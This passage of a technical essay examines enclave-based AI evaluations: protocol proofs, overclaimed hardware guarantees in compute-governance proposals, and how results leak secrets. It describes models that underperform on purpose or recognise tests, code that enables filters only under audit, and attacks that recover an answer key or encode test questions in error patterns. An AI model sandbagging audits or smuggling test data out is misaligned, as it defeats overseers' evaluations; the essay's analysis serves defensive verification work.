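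They then tried to prove the stronger property that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages. Tamarin found a violation, because anyone who records a request and later obtains the provider's key can decrypt it. They published this failure and declared the attack out of scope. An evaluation would have to account for it, since recorded weights stay valuable for a long time.

Their formula for correct results is weaker than agreement. It reads

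$$\mathsf{UsrTrustRes}(tm,zy,tr,in,res)@i\Rightarrow \mathsf{compute}(tm,zy,tr,in)=res$$

where $tm$ is the state of the trusted software, $zy$ the language runtime, $tr$ the program and $in$ the input. The right-hand side says that the result has the correct value. It contains no event for a computation, so the formula alone does not guarantee that an enclave computed the result afresh for this request. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the difference hardly matters. For an evaluation that someone repeats to see whether a model has changed, it could.

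The proof covers the protocol's messages. Nobody has proved anything about the code of Hacher's trusted software, which has about 1.1 million lines, less than a quarter of what an ordinary confidential virtual machine needs.

### Guarantees in proposals for AI agreements

Enclave evaluations also appear in proposals for verifying agreements between companies or states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip. The second processor could certify how much computing power a training run used, or that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, without revealing the model. They are confident that some version is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

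The companion report on engineering, Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), mostly lists requirements. These include letting outsiders verify the system's integrity and having the system ready for large data centres by 2027. Petrie and Aarne present both as design goals, not results.

Such claims tend to get stronger when other people repeat them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the same devices as "ensuring agreed-upon limits are never exceeded". The paper also calls them conceptual, but a policymaker who remembers one phrase will probably remember "never exceeded". O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They suggest that auditors could evaluate models inside enclaves without access to the weights, and they list possible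 attacks and open questions, including what changes to hardware and protocols would let enclaves verify training across many machines.

This literature proposes formal verification as a way to make such systems trustworthy. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that a powerful AI can find the proofs, and that people need to understand only the specification and a proof checker of a few hundred lines. This is a good answer to the worry that a proof contains a mistake, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the specification. The proof for WPA2's handshake, for example, was correct, but its specification left out key installation.

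Other advocates state the condition as part of the claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines its guarantees relative to a model of the world, much as a symbolic proof is relative to a model of the attacker. It also says that formal verification is often hard even for fairly simple programs. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), formal verification gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also says that formal verification is labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex software or hardware.

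Critics object to the term "provable security" itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Muehlhauser's warning that nobody should take it as a 100 percent guarantee, because we can never be certain that our formal reasoning contains no errors. For protocols, such errors are probably the smaller problem. Tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin rarely report that a property holds in the model when it does not, whereas researchers have repeatedly violated the hardware assumptions since 2025. The same paper quotes an objection that fits enclaves better, that deduction suits algorithms as logical structures. The chip that runs an algorithm is a physical object and can fail even if the deduction is sound.

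### How claims outgrow proofs

The most common error in these works is to present a hardware assumption as cryptography. Schnabl and colleagues write that enclaves can give "zero-knowledge-proof-like guarantees", and Petrie and Aarne call their automated checks "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof", in addition to the "cryptographic guarantees" of the Gemini pilot. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Even a cheater who owns the computer can forge one only by solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible, but he can forge an enclave's report with one leaked attestation key. The qualifiers "like" and "hardware-backed" are accurate, but they are easy to drop in a summary.

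Some claims also apply what was tested or proved about one part of a system to the whole. Beers and Toner wrote after the 2024 trial that the foundational research challenges "have already been addressed" and that the remaining work was engineering. They added that the enclave had produced certificates proving that it ran only approved code, but the trial had tested joint approval, not attestation. The dispute over the libcrux library concerned the same kind of error. Calling Hacher "formally verified" without mentioning the protocol would repeat it.

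Proofs can go out of date when the design changes. The largest models no longer fit on one H100, so Trask and colleagues want to move to clusters of machines. A proof for a single enclave has no rule for sending weights between machines, so it would not show that every machine in the cluster is a genuine enclave. Some changes are harmless, such as the switch to quantum-resistant key encapsulation that Schnabl and colleagues suggest for their protocol.

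Papers sometimes present a proof's assumption as its result. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* states that the enclave's integrity "is guaranteed by Tamarin's assumption" that every party follows its rules, and adds that others verify those rules through the attestation report. Assuming that an enclave follows its rules does not guarantee that a real machine will, and the report contains a hash of the code, not a check of what the code does. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) similarly states that a report "attests correct code execution". This is false for some processors, because StackWarp can make a running enclave behave incorrectly without changing its measurement.

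Finally, authors may treat the absence of known attacks as security. Duddu and He attack their own system with adversaries who know its defences, and reason that it should therefore withstand the weaker attacks that occur in practice. This is a sensible test, but the next attacker may try a different kind of attack rather than a weaker one. Hacher's paper includes a table that matches about ten possible attacks to defences, but the table covers only the attacks it lists. The paper's Tamarin proof covers every attack that the model can express, including those nobody thought of.

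### Facts that lie outside the protocol

Suppose a team avoids all these errors and proves secrecy and agreement for a protocol on sound hardware. Agreement then guarantees that the enclave computed R from the weights W and the tests T using the measured code. Several questions that matter to D and E remain open.

The measurement identifies a program but does not establish whether it is benign, so somebody still has to read the code. The procedure of Trask and colleagues uses a list of permitted functions, which is a clever way to approve code without seeing all of it. But harmless functions can be combined into a harmful program. For example, code that only multiplies and adds numbers can still encode a secret in its output or running time. If the list contains no mistakes, it stops direct transmission over the network, but it leaves other routes such as these open.

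Another question is whether the tested model is the deployed one. In the Gemini pilot, Google chose which weights to load, and AVERI had no way to compare them with those behind Google's public service. Including a hash of the weights W in the result helps only if someone later checks which model customers get. Schnabl and colleagues designed a second enclave to do this. It reads the published audit, accepts a model only if its hash matches, and signs each answer together with the prompt, the hash and the audit score. In their example, the operator of a self-driving car could later show in court that the model in control had passed an audit.

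The optional preparation stage weakens this link. It lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and deploy the original, on the grounds that the copy approximates the original. The report proves where the copy came from but doesn't prove that it behaves like the original. In the paper's tests, a compressed Llama model in the enclave correctly answered 51.4 percent of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. An uncompressed version on a graphics card, with somewhat different settings, reached 58.9 percent. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap of this size could hide the ability the auditor is looking for.

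For developers who do not want to serve customers from enclaves, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes to check random parts of the model's computation. If a fraction $f$ of the parts is wrong, $k$ independent checks find at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If a tenth of the parts are wrong, 50 checks will find at least one of them 99.5 percent of the time. The method relies on the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal values, and the paper supports this with experiments. The method verifies approximate correctness, so a slightly altered model might pass.

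A protocol also cannot reveal whether the model underperformed on purpose. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that do this as a reason for better audits, but their protocol would still certify the low score. Petrie and colleagues call robust evaluation of such models "a very difficult open problem". They think hardware could perhaps show that nobody trained a model to underperform, but that doing so while preserving privacy would also be very difficult. Hiding T prevents D from tuning the model to the exact questions, but the model may still recognize that it is taking a test. Code that E cannot inspect could also switch on extra safety filters whenever it runs in an enclave.

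### What the result reveals

Even an honest enclave has to release R, and R depends on both secrets. Duddu and He make the same point about enclaves in general, since a model that runs inside one can still repeat confidential input in its answers. How much can get out depends on the number of possible results. A score on 1,000 questions is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, while a list of right and wrong answers can take $2^{1000}$ forms. The maximum amounts of information are

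$$\log_2 1001\approx 9.97\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2 2^{1000}=1000\text{ bits}$$

An honest evaluation usually reveals less than the maximum. If everyone already expects each answer to have an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the score carries about 6 bits and the list about 880. The maximum matters when someone has designed a model or a test to leak as much information as possible.

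The limit also applies to guessing. If D could guess a secret about T with probability $p$ beforehand, D can guess it with probability at most $Np$ after seeing one of $N$ possible results. A factor of 1,001 makes no practical difference for a secret 128-bit key, but the bound offers no protection when the secret is whether T contains a particular item. D can upload a model that answers only that item correctly and gives nonsense for everything else, so the score is 1 if the item is in T and 0 if it is not.

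Item-by-item results permit a much worse attack. Suppose T has 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, always in the same order, and D receives the full list of right and wrong answers. D uploads a model that always answers A, then one that always answers B, then one that always answers C. After these three runs, D knows the entire answer key without having seen any of the questions. A fourth model can then get a perfect score by counting the questions and looking up each answer by its number. If D had received only totals, D would have learned only how many times each letter occurs in the key.

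E can detect this attack because the signed results contain a different $h(W)$ each time. E can also shuffle the questions before every run and refuse to let D test one model after another.

A more capable cheating model could read the questions and choose which ones to answer wrongly, so that the pattern of errors encodes their text. The table shows how many runs it would need to send out a test set of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, if it could use the full capacity of each format. The last row assumes responses of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 17 bits per token.

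| Format of R for 1,000 questions | Maximum per run | Runs to send out one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers | About 10 bits | About 800,000 |
| One 64-bit number, such as an unrounded average | 64 bits | 125,000 |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits | 8,000 |
| Full responses | 5.1 million bits | 2 |

An unrounded average looks like a single score but can carry more than six times as much information as a rounded one. Rounding inside the enclave removes this extra capacity, and the measured code can enforce the rounding by rejecting anything except a whole number from 0 to 1,000. This matters most in the fuller protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, where the evaluator's secret code produces the result.

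In the Gemini pilot, R was larger than the general procedure suggests. The procedure ends with aggregate metrics, but AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them by hand. This did not endanger the prompts, because the responses went to the evaluator's side, but it gave AVERI what an ordinary customer of the model sees, which includes some information about W. At 5.1 million bits per run, copying a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take about 220,000 runs, so stealing the whole model this way is unrealistic. Partial theft is more realistic. Schnabl and colleagues list extraction through prompts as a remaining gap, and cite 2024 work in which Carlini and colleagues stole part of a production language model.

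A hard limit on R is impractical where people need to read text. Duddu and He instead train the model to resist revealing its input and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Their tests found negligible leakage, but that result covers only the attacks they tested, whereas the limit on a numerical score holds for any model and any test code.

That limit applies only to R. An enclave that releases a single rounded number can still leak all of T through a covert channel like the one in SNPeek, if the model's code cooperates with someone who watches the machine.
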